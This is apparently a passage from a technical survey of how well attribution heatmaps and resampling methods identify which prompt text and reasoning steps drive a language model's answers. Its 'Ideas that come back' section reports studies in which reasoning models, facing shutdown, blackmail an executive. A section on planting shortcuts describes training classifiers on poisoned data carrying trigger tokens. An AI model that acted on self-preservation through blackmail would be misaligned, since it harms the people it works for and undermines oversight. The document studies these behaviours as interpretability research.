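A researcher who writes the prompt can decide in advance which few sentences the answer will require. They mix these with sentences the answer doesn't need, let the model respond, and check whether the map highlights the right ones. The test itself deletes nothing, so a map can't do well merely by picking tokens whose removal breaks the grammar. Most tests of this kind cover only the links from the prompt.

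### Distractor sentences in maths problems

Walker and Ewetz took school maths problems of at least three sentences and inserted the words "Unrelated sentence." among the real ones. They then scored the prompt for the sentence in which the model gives its answer. Their measure, attribution coverage, is the fraction of real sentences whose score falls within a set range. With $n$ real sentences, and $r_j$ for sentence $j$'s share of the total score,

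$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\Big[\tfrac{1}{2n} \le r_j \le \tfrac{3}{2n}\Big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. If there are three real sentences, each one has to receive between a sixth and a half of the total. The table shows the average coverage with direct scores and with CAGE, which follows the scores back through the reasoning.

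| Model | Integrated gradients: direct | with CAGE | Masking sentences: direct | with CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.43 |

Across the five sources of base scores, CAGE had higher coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons. The gains were large for masking and small or absent for integrated gradients.

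A map with no information can get a perfect score. If we add three distractors to the baker prompt and colour all six sentences equally, each real sentence gets a sixth of the total, so coverage is 1, well above anything in the table. CAGE earlier gave the baker's three sentences scores of 0.23, 0.23 and 0.54. No attribution goes to distractors, but the third score is over the limit, so coverage is only 2/3. A flat map scores 1 whenever the distractors don't outnumber the real sentences, as in the example that Walker and Ewetz print, where real sentences and distractors alternate.

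Higher coverage can therefore mean that a map highlights more of the evidence or just that it spreads its scores more evenly. Summing over many paths may well do some of both. The share of the total score assigned to real sentences would be a better measure, since it gives the flat map 1/2 and the baker map 1. The distractors are also very easy to dismiss, because their wording marks them as irrelevant. A distractor such as "The bakery has 6 ovens" would make the test harder.

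### Needles and variable chains

Pan and colleagues used two kinds of planted evidence from RULER. In the needle-in-a-haystack tasks, they hid sentences such as "The special magic number for X is Y" in essays and asked for several of the numbers. In variable tracking, the evidence is the chain of assignments (X1 = V, X2 = X1 and so on) that leads to the requested value. The prompts in the reported tests had 1,024 tokens. Pan and colleagues kept only the examples that the model answered correctly and measured recall, the fraction of evidence tokens that ranked in the top 10% of input tokens by score. A random ranking would have a recall of about 10%.

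In the earlier example, where the reasoning absorbed the score, recall was 26% when the model answered directly and less than 10% when it reasoned first.

Liang and colleagues ran the same kinds of test with DeltaTrace, allowing a larger share of the tokens for longer chains. The table shows recall for Qwen3-8B, in per cent.

| Task | Share of tokens allowed | Masking sentences | IFR | AttnLRP | FlashTrace | DeltaTrace |
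|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 keys | 10% | 39 | 47 | 21 | 46 | 67 |
| 4 keys | 10% | 9 | 33 | 20 | 40 | 47 |
| 8 keys | 10% | 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 14 |
| 2 hops, 3 chains | 10% | 27 | 81 | 83 | 72 | 94 |
| 4 hops, 1 chain | 10% | 19 | 70 | 71 | 68 | 71 |
| 6 hops, 1 chain | 20% | 34 | 84 | 85 | 82 | 95 |
| 10 hops, 1 chain | 30% | 41 | 83 | 77 | 83 | 91 |

DeltaTrace has the highest recall in every row, though by less than a point with four hops. Recall with eight keys is low partly because the needles don't all fit in the top 10% of tokens. If each needle sentence has 20 tokens, eight of them take up 160, but the top 10% of a 1,024-token prompt is only 102 tokens, so even a perfect ranking would recover 64%. This limit doesn't explain a recall of 1%, which is far below chance and suggests that other text systematically outranked the needles.

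The comparison with FlashTrace depends heavily on which tokens are ranked. On the task with two hops and three chains, Pan and colleagues reported a recall of 70% for FlashTrace, 21% for AttnLRP and 14% for IFR. In Liang and colleagues' version, AttnLRP and IFR are both above 80% and ahead of FlashTrace. Pan and colleagues ranked the whole input, while Liang and colleagues ranked only the tokens in the body of the passage. In the first test, the older methods had probably given their top scores to the question and the instructions. That is hard to call a mistake, because a model couldn't answer the question without using it. Most of FlashTrace's apparent lead on this task seems to come from counting the question as irrelevant.

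On HotpotQA, where the model combines facts from several encyclopedia paragraphs, Liang and colleagues counted the examples in which the 30% of the text that a method scored highest included every supporting sentence. The count was 42 of 48 for AttnLRP, 41 each for DeltaTrace and IFR, and 36 for FlashTrace, so DeltaTrace's advantage over the older methods disappears on the most natural of these texts. With Qwen3.5-9B, they compared only the two newer methods, and the count was 46 for DeltaTrace and 28 for FlashTrace.

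### A stress test for longer prompts

In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) hid one sentence, 'The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is "Yin"', in prompts of up to 10,000 tokens. They used invented names so the model couldn't have learned the answer in training. Their measure, the hit ratio, is the share of the total score assigned to the secret sentence, the question and the system prompt (the opening instructions). Unlike Pan and colleagues, they count the question as relevant.

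They also introduced attention-bias optimisation (ABO), a method that grew out of an experiment in which they hid three contradictory passwords in one prompt. The model preferred the first. They then added a constant to the second message's attention scores, before the model turned those scores into weights. As they increased the constant, the probability of the second password rose from about 14% to 40%, and the model switched its answer to that password.

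ABO gives each input token $i$ a bias $\alpha_i$, which it adds to the attention that the token receives in every head and layer. It then searches for the biases that minimise

$$-\log p(y \mid x, \alpha) + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(\alpha_i)$$

where $y$ is the output token to explain, $x$ is the prompt, $\sigma$ squeezes each bias into the range from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly to discourage large biases. The learned biases are the scores. One oddity is that lowering every bias by the same amount leaves all the attention weights unchanged but reduces the penalty. The formula therefore has no minimum, and the scores must depend to some extent on where the search starts and stops.

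The table shows hit ratios for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, in per cent.

| Method | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 7.2 | 0.7 |
| Size of gradient | 10.2 | 1.2 |
| Gradient times input | 13.6 | 1.8 |
| TokenSHAP | 15.5 | 3.7 |
| AtMan | 20.2 | 3.1 |
| AT2 | 20.4 | 5.6 |
| ABO | 45.3 | 15.4 |

At 10,000 tokens, every older method puts more than 94% of its score on irrelevant text, and ABO still puts 85% there. In Zhang and colleagues' heatmap for AT2, the colour on irrelevant text falls mostly on common function words and punctuation.

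Zhang and colleagues conclude that the older methods collapse in long prompts, but their results also support a milder conclusion, because the hit ratio falls with length even when the ranking stays perfect. Suppose 75 relevant tokens score 10 each and every other token scores 1. The hit ratio is 45% in a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 7% in one of 10,000, though the relevant tokens rank highest in both. Measured against the hit ratio that equal scores would give, AT2 improves from about 3 times that baseline to about 8 times.

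In another experiment that supports this reading, they removed the lowest-scored 90% of the tokens in long documents and had Qwen3-14B answer questions from the rest. Accuracy was 65% with ABO's scores, 56% with AT2's and 41% with the size of the gradient, but only 4% with the uninformative baseline. The older methods evidently rank text much better than their hit ratios suggest. The small stray scores on irrelevant tokens are still a serious problem for anyone who sums token scores over passages, since a long irrelevant passage can then outscore a short relevant one.

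Zhang and colleagues also tried attention biases on written reasoning. They collected 50 maths problems that a reasoning model had got wrong by misreading the question, for example by overlooking "remaining" in "25% of the remaining". They picked out the misread words by hand and raised the attention to them. The model then wrote new reasoning and got 45 of the 50 right. This is good evidence that attention to the prompt affects the reasoning, but not that ABO's scores would have found the misread words, because a person chose them.

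### Tracing a claim through an agent's conversation

An AI agent that looks things up for a customer may state a fact many turns after that fact first appeared. *Tokengeist* describes an airline conversation in which the agent promises a full refund from travel insurance in turn 28. The promise is based on the customer's illness (turn 23) and an insurance entry in a database result (turn 9), which the agent found through a user ID given in turn 3. A single attribution pass gives the highest score to turn 27, which confirms the cancellation but doesn't mention insurance.

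The method, also called Tokengeist, repeats the attribution backward. It scores every earlier sentence for the claim, gives each turn the score of its best sentence, and keeps the top three turns. What happens next depends on who wrote the turn:

- A turn from the user, or the system prompt, is a source, and the search stops there.
- If the agent wrote it, the whole turn becomes the next thing to explain.
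- For a tool result, the search follows a fixed link to the turn in which the agent called the tool.

Tokengeist's search goes at most eight links deep, then drops any link that scores less than 85% of the strongest link from the same turn. CAGE multiplies scores along paths, but Tokengeist uses them only to choose where to look next, so errors in the size of the scores affect Tokengeist less.

The benchmark has 3,970 claims from 685 conversations. Most come from TauBench, a set of simulated airline and retail service calls. The average TauBench claim is about seven links from its furthest source. Source recall is the share of original sources that a method reaches. Edge F1 is the F1 score for the links between turns. The table shows averages, in per cent, over four open models on TauBench.

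| Scores | Source recall: one pass | traced | Edge F1: one pass | traced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged attention | 15.4 | 86.9 | 18.8 | 52.5 |
| AT2 | 19.9 | 86.2 | 18.1 | 54.5 |
| ContextCite | 24.0 | 78.2 | 17.1 | 48.6 |
| Text similarity | 39.8 | 76.5 | 10.3 | 14.7 |

Tracing raises source recall from 18% to 87% for the two attention-based scores together. The fixed links from tool results to tool calls account for very little of this gain. On their own, they raise the source recall of averaged attention by less than one percentage point, although they account for about a third of its gain in edge F1.

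ContextCite scores a sentence by the effect of blocking it, so it measures something closer to reliance. It recovers the links nearly as well as attention does, and better with two of the four models. But it needs 64 forward passes for each call, while attention needs one. With one of the models, tracing a claim on TauBench took 70 seconds on average with ContextCite and about 1.2 seconds with averaged attention.

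Text similarity, in the last row of the table, compares the meaning of sentences with a small separate model and uses nothing from inside the model under study, yet it reaches 76.5% of the sources. Source recall must therefore depend much more on the backward search than on whether the scores reflect what the model relied on. It also doesn't penalise extra turns, and the search builds graphs of about 18 turns on average in conversations of about 27, though pruning thins the graphs before grading. Edge F1 does penalise extra links, and on that measure the scores that use the model do far better than text similarity.

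Two features of the benchmark limit even that result. First, language models wrote the reference graphs. People reviewed the graphs for 100 claims and settled the 1.1% of cases on which no two annotating models agreed. *Tokengeist* says its results measure agreement with this annotation, not with the causal structure inside the model. Second, GPT-4.1 wrote the TauBench conversations, but the attention data came from smaller open models. The table therefore shows how a different model's attention is distributed over the transcript.

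To check whether this mattered, *Tokengeist* had two of the open models rewrite the agent's turns and then explain their own text. Averaged attention's source recall still rose from 31% to 89% for Llama and from 27% to 91% for Qwen. These figures cover only the 10% to 13% of claims for which the rewritten conversation stayed close enough to the original.

### What should matter and what did

In all these tests, the annotator knows which text the answer requires, but a correct answer doesn't show that the model used it. In the variable-tracking tasks with one chain, the passage may contain only one value, so a model could report it without following the assignments in between. If it did, a heatmap that gave those assignments low scores would be accurate but would still have low recall. With HotpotQA, the model may have learned the answer from an encyclopedia article in its training data. Invented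 passwords rule out this possibility, but most questions that people want explained are about the real world.

The text marked as irrelevant may also influence the answer. Zhang and colleagues say that their filler text has no causal effect on it, but that is an assumption until someone removes the filler and measures the change. When the evidence reaches the answer only through the reasoning, as with the baker's trays, a perfectly accurate map of direct effects would fail the test. High recall is therefore best taken as evidence that a method is good at finding sources, which is useful to someone checking a claim.

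Keeping only the examples that the model answered correctly makes it more likely that the model used the evidence. It also leaves out the cases where an engineer most needs a heatmap, because a model that answered incorrectly may have relied on the text that the annotator marked as irrelevant.

### Planting a shortcut in training

A researcher who also controls the training can make the model depend on something they chose. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) did this with classifiers of film reviews and online comments. They invented new tokens, inserted them into copies of real texts, and set each copy's label by a rule. In the simplest version, one token always meant a negative review and another a positive one. In a harder version, two tokens appeared together and their order decided the label. The altered copies added 20% to the training data.

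Bastings and colleagues then checked that the models had learned the rule. On new texts where only the planted tokens determined the label, the trained models were right at least 99.7% of the time. Models of the same design trained without the altered copies scored 50%, which is chance, so nothing else in those texts predicted the label. The planted tokens are therefore a much firmer standard than an annotator's opinion. A good heatmap should rank them highest, and the researchers measured how often this happened.

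Some of the most popular methods did poorly even on simple shortcuts, but a method that earlier work had considered too simple did very well for BERT, a widely used transformer. Details such as the reference input, or whether to explain a probability or the raw score behind it, could also change the results considerably.

*Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (2022) shows that scores can reveal a shortcut to someone who isn't looking for a particular one. It grouped film reviews by which words had large gradients, and one of the three groups contained all 227 reviews with the planted pair of tokens and no others.

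Both studies used classifiers, but the idea would also work for written reasoning. One could train a model so that a marker word in the prompt determines the answer, whatever the sum is, and check whether the heatmap links that word to the answer. A marker inside a reasoning step would test the link from step to answer, and none of the tests above has a verified standard for that link. The check on new texts would matter even more with such a marker, because the model might learn to write it without using it.

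Finding a planted token would still be weaker evidence about ordinary reasoning. A single strange token that fully determines the output is about the easiest thing for a heatmap to find. Bastings and colleagues deliberately kept to shortcuts based on specific words, since highlighting can't show a more abstract rule. The influence of a plan like S1 is spread over a whole sentence and depends on what the model writes next. A method that fails to find a planted token is unlikely to find that influence, but a method that finds the token may still miss it.

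## Comparison with resampled reasoning

Resampling can show whether a reasoning step mattered, which most tests with planted evidence don't check. *Thought Anchors* resampled 20 traces and also mapped them with two methods that need less compute, one using attention weights and the other blocking attention. We can therefore see whether these maps pick out the same sentences as resampling.

### Resampling a trace sentence by sentence

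Bogdan and colleagues studied R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. They ran it ten times on each of 1,000 problems from the MATH dataset and chose 10 that it solved 25% to 75% of the time. (If a model always gets a problem right, no sentence can make much difference.) For each problem, they kept one trace that ended in the right answer and one that ended in a wrong one.

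Each sentence has 100 continuations, called rollouts, that start from the text just before it. The next sentence's rollouts start with the earlier sentence in place, so they show what happens when it stays in.

The model often writes much the same sentence again, and those runs reveal little about what would happen without it. Bogdan and colleagues therefore converted each sentence into a vector with a small language model. They kept only the runs whose new sentence had a cosine similarity to the original below 0.8, the median in their data. If $S_i$ is the original sentence, $T_i$ its replacement and $A$ the final answer, then

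$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A \mid S_i)\,\big]$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$, the KL divergence, is zero when the two distributions of answers are identical and grows as they differ more. The result is called counterfactual importance.

GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight types. Plans and expressions of doubt, including backtracking, had higher counterfactual importance than calculations and recalled facts. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave a similar result. In the trace about the base-16 number, the most important sentence proposed converting the number to decimal. Until then the model had been heading for the wrong answer, 20 bits. Bogdan and colleagues print five alternative sentences, three of which led to a wrong answer.

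The filter may explain some of the low scores for calculations. Sentence vectors capture topic better than digits, so "4 × 12 = 48" and "4 × 12 = 46" would probably count as the same sentence. The filter would then throw out the runs in which the calculation went wrong.

### Why forced answers favour calculations

An older way to measure a step's importance is to interrupt the model and make it answer immediately. Bogdan and colleagues tried this too, adding a phrase like "Therefore, the final answer is" after each sentence and sampling 100 answers. Calculations had the largest effect by this measure.

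The baker problem shows why. The table gives invented probabilities that the model answers 18.

| Text so far | Forced to answer now | Left to finish its reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Prompt and S1 (the plan) | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Prompt, S1 and S2 (4 × 12 = 48) | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Prompt and S1 to S3 (48 − 30 = 18) | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A plan hardly helps a model that has to answer immediately, so with forced answers the plan scores 0.01 and each calculation scores 0.19. When the model can finish its reasoning, the plan scores 0.06 and each calculation only 0.02, because the model would almost certainly have done the calculations anyway.

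Measures that keep the written text fixed have the same tendency. *Beyond Uniform Credit* (2026) masks spans of reasoning and records how much the probability of the answer falls. Among 13,737 spans, calculation chains were enriched 11-fold in the spans it marked as critical.

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupted one step, cut off everything after it and measured how far the model's confidence in the right answer fell. The effect peaked 70% to 85% of the way through the reasoning, for instance at step 5 of 6 on school maths problems. They call this point the reasoning horizon and conclude that later steps contribute little. But a model can easily copy a wrong number that comes just before a forced answer, so a late peak is unsurprising. It doesn't show that the early steps had little influence on what the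 model went on to write.

On a set of logic problems, Gemma-2-9B, one of the models tested, got 99% right and became about 50% more confident in the right answer when its reasoning was corrupted. That suggests it didn't need the reasoning, though the corrupted versions were shorter, which may have helped.

### Two cheaper maps

For the attention map, Bogdan and colleagues measured how much attention each sentence receives from distant later sentences in each attention head. Most heads spread their attention fairly evenly, but a few concentrate it on a handful of sentences. To find these heads, the researchers computed the kurtosis of each head's scores, a statistic that is high when a few values are far above the rest. They call the heads with the highest kurtosis "receiver heads".

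Receiver heads are a fairly stable property of the model. Heads' kurtosis scores on half the problems correlated at 0.67 with their scores on the other half. The top 16 heads also tended to attend most to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60, but the correlation for randomly chosen heads was already 0.45.

Switching off the 512 heads with the highest kurtosis, out of the model's 1,920, lowered its accuracy from 64% to 28%. Switching off 512 heads that were mostly others from the same layers lowered it to 37%. So the model seems to need receiver heads somewhat more than others, but this doesn't show that the particular sentences they attend to are the ones that matter.

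Receiver heads attend most to plans, doubts and self-checks. Plans and doubts also have high counterfactual importance, but self-checks have relatively little. A self-check shaded dark in an attention map may therefore have had little influence on the answer.

The other map comes from blocking attention to one sentence at a time, as in the grid for the base-16 problem. Bogdan and colleagues call this attention suppression and use it to isolate direct effects.

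### How well the maps agree with resampling

The comparison uses the links between each step and later steps rather than the final answer. Bogdan and colleagues used the rollouts to estimate how much each sentence changes the chance that a given later sentence, or one close in meaning, appears. For example, in a trace about counting digits in page numbers, a plan to count the 4's in the units place raised the chance of "Starting with the 4's" by 0.39.

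| Maps compared | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Receiver heads and resampling | 0.22 |
| Suppression and resampling, all pairs | 0.20 |
| Suppression and resampling, sentences fewer than five apart | 0.34 |
| Receiver heads and suppression | 0.19 |

The correlation with resampling was positive in 18 of the 20 traces for receiver heads and in 19 for suppression, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Bogdan and colleagues call the suppression results substantial, given that the methods measure partly different effects and that resampling is noisy.

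The resampling estimates are noisy. With 100 rollouts that keep a sentence and about 50 that replace it with something different, the standard error of a difference in probability can reach 0.09, and some of the individual effects listed are only 0.06.

But noise in resampling would have to be extreme to hide a strong relationship. Suppose two independent rounds of resampling would correlate at 0.5. Correcting for this noise would raise a correlation of 0.20 to only 0.28. The true correlation could be 0.8 only if the two rounds correlated at about 0.06, which would make resampling nearly useless as a standard.

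The difference between direct and total effects is a better explanation. It fits the higher correlation for nearby sentences, which have less text between them for indirect effects to pass through. Both measures may also fall with distance, which would produce some correlation even if they differed on which sentences matter. If the difference between direct and total effects is the right explanation, suppression could be an excellent measure of direct effects, but this comparison can't confirm that because resampling measures total effects.

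A correlation of 0.22 between the attention and resampling scores is too weak to support claims about single steps. If the scores follow a roughly bell-shaped joint distribution, the attention map puts two random sentences in the same order as resampling about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A sentence in the darkest tenth of the map has about an 18% chance of being in the top tenth by resampling. This might be good enough for choosing which sentences to resample first, especially since the attention map takes very little compute.

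Agreement can be much higher when both measures hold the text fixed. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026), Im, Oldfield and colleagues studied how a suggestion in the prompt affects a model's judgement of ethical dilemmas. They trained a small module to edit the model's internal vectors so that its word probabilities for a stored response would change as if someone had added or removed the suggestion. They scored the edit at each token with integrated gradients, then cancelled ten edits per response, one at a time, to measure each one's effect. The median rank correlation between the scores and the measured effects was 0.58 in one model and 0.68 in another.

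These figures come from an easy comparison, because five of the ten edits were the highest-scoring and the other five were random. If the top five all had larger positive effects than the rest, a method that separated the two groups but ordered the edits within each group at random would average 0.76. Edit size alone scored 0.36 and 0.53. Still, the results make it more plausible that the low correlations in *Thought Anchors* come partly from comparing fixed text with resampled text.

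### Ideas that come back

Deleted ideas often reappear later in a trace, so in *Thought Branches* Macar and colleagues also measured how persistent these ideas are. They resample from a sentence, look for a close match in the new text, resample again from that match, and count the rounds until the idea no longer reappears. They call this count the sentence's resilience.

They applied this to four reasoning models in the blackmail scenario, where a model managing a company's email learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The test used 20 traces from each model, all ending in blackmail. Remarks about self-preservation were the least resilient type of sentence in all four models, usually disappearing within one to four rounds.

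Ordinary counterfactual importance was roughly the same for every type of sentence. Macar and colleagues therefore defined a stricter version, counterfactual++ importance, that uses only the rollouts in which the sentence's idea never returns. Planning sentences stood out on this measure, while self-preservation sentences had a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. For a yes-or-no outcome near 50%, that is a shift of 2 to 4 percentage points.

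The result for self-preservation is more convincing than the one for plans. The stricter measure selects rollouts by what the model wrote later, and a rollout that ends in blackmail will nearly always contain a plan for it. Excluding rollouts with such a plan therefore excludes most of the blackmail, whether or not the original planning sentence caused it. This selection would tend to exaggerate a sentence's importance, so a score near zero for self-preservation is informative.

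Macar and colleagues also tested whether the source of a replacement sentence matters, by inserting sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns and similar thoughts into the traces. Sentences written by hand, or taken from other models or other runs, had small and inconsistent effects on the decision to blackmail. Sentences that the model produced at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. Tests that insert text from other sources may therefore underestimate a step's importance.

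On maths problems, 32% of the model's own resampled sentences had no apparent effect on the reasoning that followed, compared with only 9% of handwritten ones. A handwritten correction may be easier to fit into a calculation than into a decision about what to do.

Influence can also be spread across so many steps that none stands out. Macar and colleagues took 40 multiple-choice questions for which a hint, such as a professor's opinion, made a wrong answer more likely. For each question, they chose a trace that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They removed the hint from the prompt, kept only the beginning of the trace and let the model continue. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they kept more of the trace, and the increase was usually gradual.

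The hint influenced the model partly by making it write "Wait" 30% less often. A heatmap can only colour words that are in the text, so it cannot show when the model left out a step of reconsidering.

The opposite problem arises with conclusions. In a set of decisions about job applicants, "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time, but its effect under resampling was very small because the earlier reasoning had already determined the decision. A map of direct effects would probably show that sentence as one of the darkest.

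### Importance as advantage

Du and colleagues use a simpler measure from reinforcement learning, the advantage of a step. It is the chance of reaching a given answer just after the step minus the chance just before it:

$$A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s)$$

Here $s$ is the text so far, $a$ is the step, $V(s)$ is the chance without committing to the step, and $Q(s,a)$ is the chance once the model has written it. In the table for the baker problem, the plan has an advantage of 0.95 − 0.89 = 0.06. Du and colleagues mostly measure the chance of the answer that the original trace gave, whether right or wrong.

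Unlike KL divergence, advantage has a sign, so it shows whether a step moved the model toward the answer or away from it. It is also unaffected by changes among other answers. If a step makes the model switch from one wrong answer to another, the KL divergence can be large while the advantage for the right answer is zero.

They estimated each probability from 50 rollouts, using Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on maths problems. The two similar self-checks mentioned earlier come from a geometry problem. In the one that had no effect, the model checked for "an error in the problem setup". In the one that mattered, it checked "the coordinate assignment for point A" and found a sign error.

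Only about 2% of the smallest model's steps clearly changed the chance by more than 0.1 when its extended thinking mode was off, and even fewer did when it was on.

Du and colleagues then asked language models to find these steps by reading the traces. They scored these judges on a scale where random ranking gets about 0.02 and noise in the rollouts limits even a perfect judge to roughly 0.6. The best judge scored a ninth of that limit on one set of problems and a sixth of it on another. Models trained for the task reached about 0.3 on responses with wrong answers, but at most 0.10 on responses with right ones. Wrong responses may be easier because the decisive step is often the one that states the answer.

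Advantage can be low even for a step that the reasoning needs. Du and colleagues give the example of a strong model evaluating a logical expression. The model would get the right answer from any point in its reasoning, so computing one part of the expression has no advantage, even though a different result for that part might make the answer wrong.

They prove a formula that connects the two ideas. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the model writes step $a$ at that point. Compared with writing anything else, the step's effect is

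$$A_{\text{LOO}}(s, a) = \frac{A(s, a)}{1 - \pi}$$

Suppose the model writes the baker's plan in 60% of runs and multiplies 4 by 12 correctly in 97.5% of those runs.

| Step | Advantage | Chance of writing it | Effect compared with any other step |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 (the plan) | 0.06 | 0.600 | 0.15 |
| S2 (4 × 12 = 48) | 0.02 | 0.975 | 0.80 |

The plan has three times the advantage of the multiplication, but replacing the multiplication would do far more damage. Advantage is therefore better for finding where the run could have gone differently, and the last column for finding what must not go wrong. The last column is hard to measure because only two or three of 100 rollouts would contain a different second step. Bogdan and colleagues, whose estimates make a similar comparison, warn that these become unreliable with fewer than about ten rollouts in which the step differs.

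Sometimes no step has much advantage. Du and colleagues gave the smallest model 100 ethical dilemmas in which most people thought the author was in the wrong. At least one step was consequential in 58% of its responses, but in only 15% when the prompt added that an expert disagreed. The gradual influence that Macar and colleagues found may reflect a difference in method, since they removed the hint from the prompt before resampling. When the hint stays in the prompt, the model may be almost certain of its answer from the start, so the steps add little.

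### Patching a step toward a known answer

In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) changed the model's internal record of a reasoning step without changing the step's wording. The test problems are chains of two to six lookups among invented names, such as finding the r of X and then looking up something about the result. The model writes down the result of each lookup before it answers.

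For each step, they changed one fact in the prompt so that the step would have a different result and lead to a different, known answer. They ran the model on the changed prompt and saved its internal vectors at the words that state the step's result. Then they returned to the original prompt and reasoning, replaced the vectors at that step with the saved ones, and let the model continue. A step counts as load-bearing only if the model then gives the predicted answer. This test is stricter than checking whether the answer changes at all, because almost any damage to a model can change its answer.

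They also ran an ordinary behavioural test on the same problems, replacing the result in the text itself and letting the model continue. The table shows how often Qwen3-4B switched to the predicted answer.

| Change | Switched to the predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Patching a random position | 11.3% |
| Patching the step | 76.9% |
| Patching the fact in the prompt | 83% |
| Editing the step's text | 88.2% |

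Most written steps therefore carry information that the model uses. With the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, patching worked for 54.8% of steps overall, and the rate fell from 68% in problems with two lookups to 30% in those with six.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that the behavioural test, which edits the text, overstates how much the model relies on its steps. When they compared the two tests item by item, 111 steps passed only the text edit and 14 passed only the patch. The gap was largest on the easiest problems. It was 20 points on problems with two lookups and 7 points on problems with six.

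The patch may instead understate it. It replaces the vectors in one layer, at a few tokens, while the original word stays in the text, and it cuts the replacement short if the two names differ in length. Even patching the fact in the prompt, which is treated as the upper limit, worked less often than editing the text. A text edit can therefore sometimes succeed where no such patch would, so the 11-point gap does not cleanly measure the error in the behavioural test.

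The problems would make a good test for heatmaps because they include a measurement of whether each step's content affects the answer. But they are much simpler than ordinary reasoning, since each lookup has one correct result and the model has little room to solve the problem another way.

### What resampling costs

Resampling an average trace in *Thought Anchors* takes 14,400 rollouts, 100 at each of 144 sentences. If each rollout is about as long as the text it replaces, the model must write roughly 30 million tokens to explain a single answer. Blocking each sentence in turn requires processing about 600,000 tokens, all of them already written. Macar and colleagues consider resampling better suited to later analysis than to monitoring a model as it runs, though they expect that choosing positions carefully could greatly reduce the computation it needs.

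Even this many rollouts give only an imprecise estimate of one step's effect. Du and colleagues calculate that comparing 50 rollouts before a step with 50 after it can reliably detect only changes of about 0.28 or more. Detecting a change of 0.1 would take about 392 rollouts at each point. When they tested steps one at a time and repeated the test on a separate half of the rollouts, only 10% to 36% of the apparently important steps passed again.

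To solve this, they assume that the chance of the answer stays level for a while and then jumps, which lets them pool the rollouts from all the steps on each side of a jump. The steps they found this way passed the repeat test 97% to 99% of the time. But the assumption can make the method report a decisive step where there was none. In simulations where the chance rose evenly, the method credited a single step 81% of the time when the rise took five steps and 67% of the time when it took ten. The method is most likely to misplace gradual influence, like that of the hints in *Thought Branches*.

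## Patterns found by reading the maps

Because resampling takes so much compute, many studies skip it. They compute a map, look for a pattern and draw a conclusion about how the model reasons. The pattern may be real but have a more ordinary cause, because a score can depend on a piece of text's position, its length, or whether it contains an answer that the model can copy.

Some of these biases come from the attribution methods. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, measured such biases with two transformers, first on an artificial classification task and then on real sentences about causes. The methods favoured certain words and positions. A model with a strong position bias had a weak word bias, and vice versa, so a method's bias measured on one model may not hold for another.

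### Question words and longer prompts

An early study, *Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Large Language Models via Gradient-based Feature Attributions* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2023), compared two kinds of prompt. Both contained eight solved questions, but the chain-of-thought prompt also gave a short explanation before each answer. Wu and colleagues marked the words they judged relevant in each new question, such as the numbers in a maths problem, and used four gradient-based measures to estimate how much each of those words influenced the final answer. They mainly studied GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, on four sets of 50 questions.

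Wu and colleagues expected chain-of-thought prompting to raise the scores of the relevant words, but the scores fell on all four datasets and by all four measures. They suggest dilution, since a longer text has more tokens to share the influence. Alternatively, the answer may now depend on the question through the explanation, which absorbs the score. Replacing the explanation with unrelated text of the same length could separate the two. If the scores fall just as far, length is enough to explain the drop.

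They also found that with chain-of-thought prompting, the scores of relevant words changed less when someone reworded the question and varied less across 20 random runs. But smaller scores also vary less in absolute terms. If rewording raises a score from 10 to 14 with one prompt and from 1.0 to 1.4 with the other, the second change is a tenth the size, but both are increases of 40%. Dividing the spread by the average score would show whether the scores became steadier relative to their size.

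Even if it did, this wouldn't explain why reasoning helps, because reasoning noticeably improved these models' accuracy only on film reviews, from 50% to 64%.

Length can also inflate a segment's score if the map sums scores over its tokens. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) reports that answer tokens in three distilled reasoning models pay substantial attention to the reasoning, and treats this as a sign that the reasoning plays a significant role. Ruling out length would require comparing each segment's share of the attention with its share of the tokens.

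### Numbers in GPT-4's reasoning

*Shapley Value Attribution in Chain of Thought*, a 2023 forum post, combined a map with an intervention. It took grade-school maths problems that the model had answered correctly, changed one random number in the reasoning by up to 3, discarded everything after that number and let the model continue. GPT-4 still reached the right answer 68% of the time, compared with 33% for GPT-3.5. Even on problems that GPT-4 couldn't solve without reasoning, the figure was 65%.

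The post then estimated how much each number in the text depended on earlier numbers. It used Shapley values because they still give credit to a value that the text repeats. It replaced missing numbers with underscores, set negative scores to zero and scaled the rest to sum to one. In the example shown, some numbers looked like copies of earlier ones, and the 3 in "23 − 20 = 3" depended heavily on the 23 and the 20.

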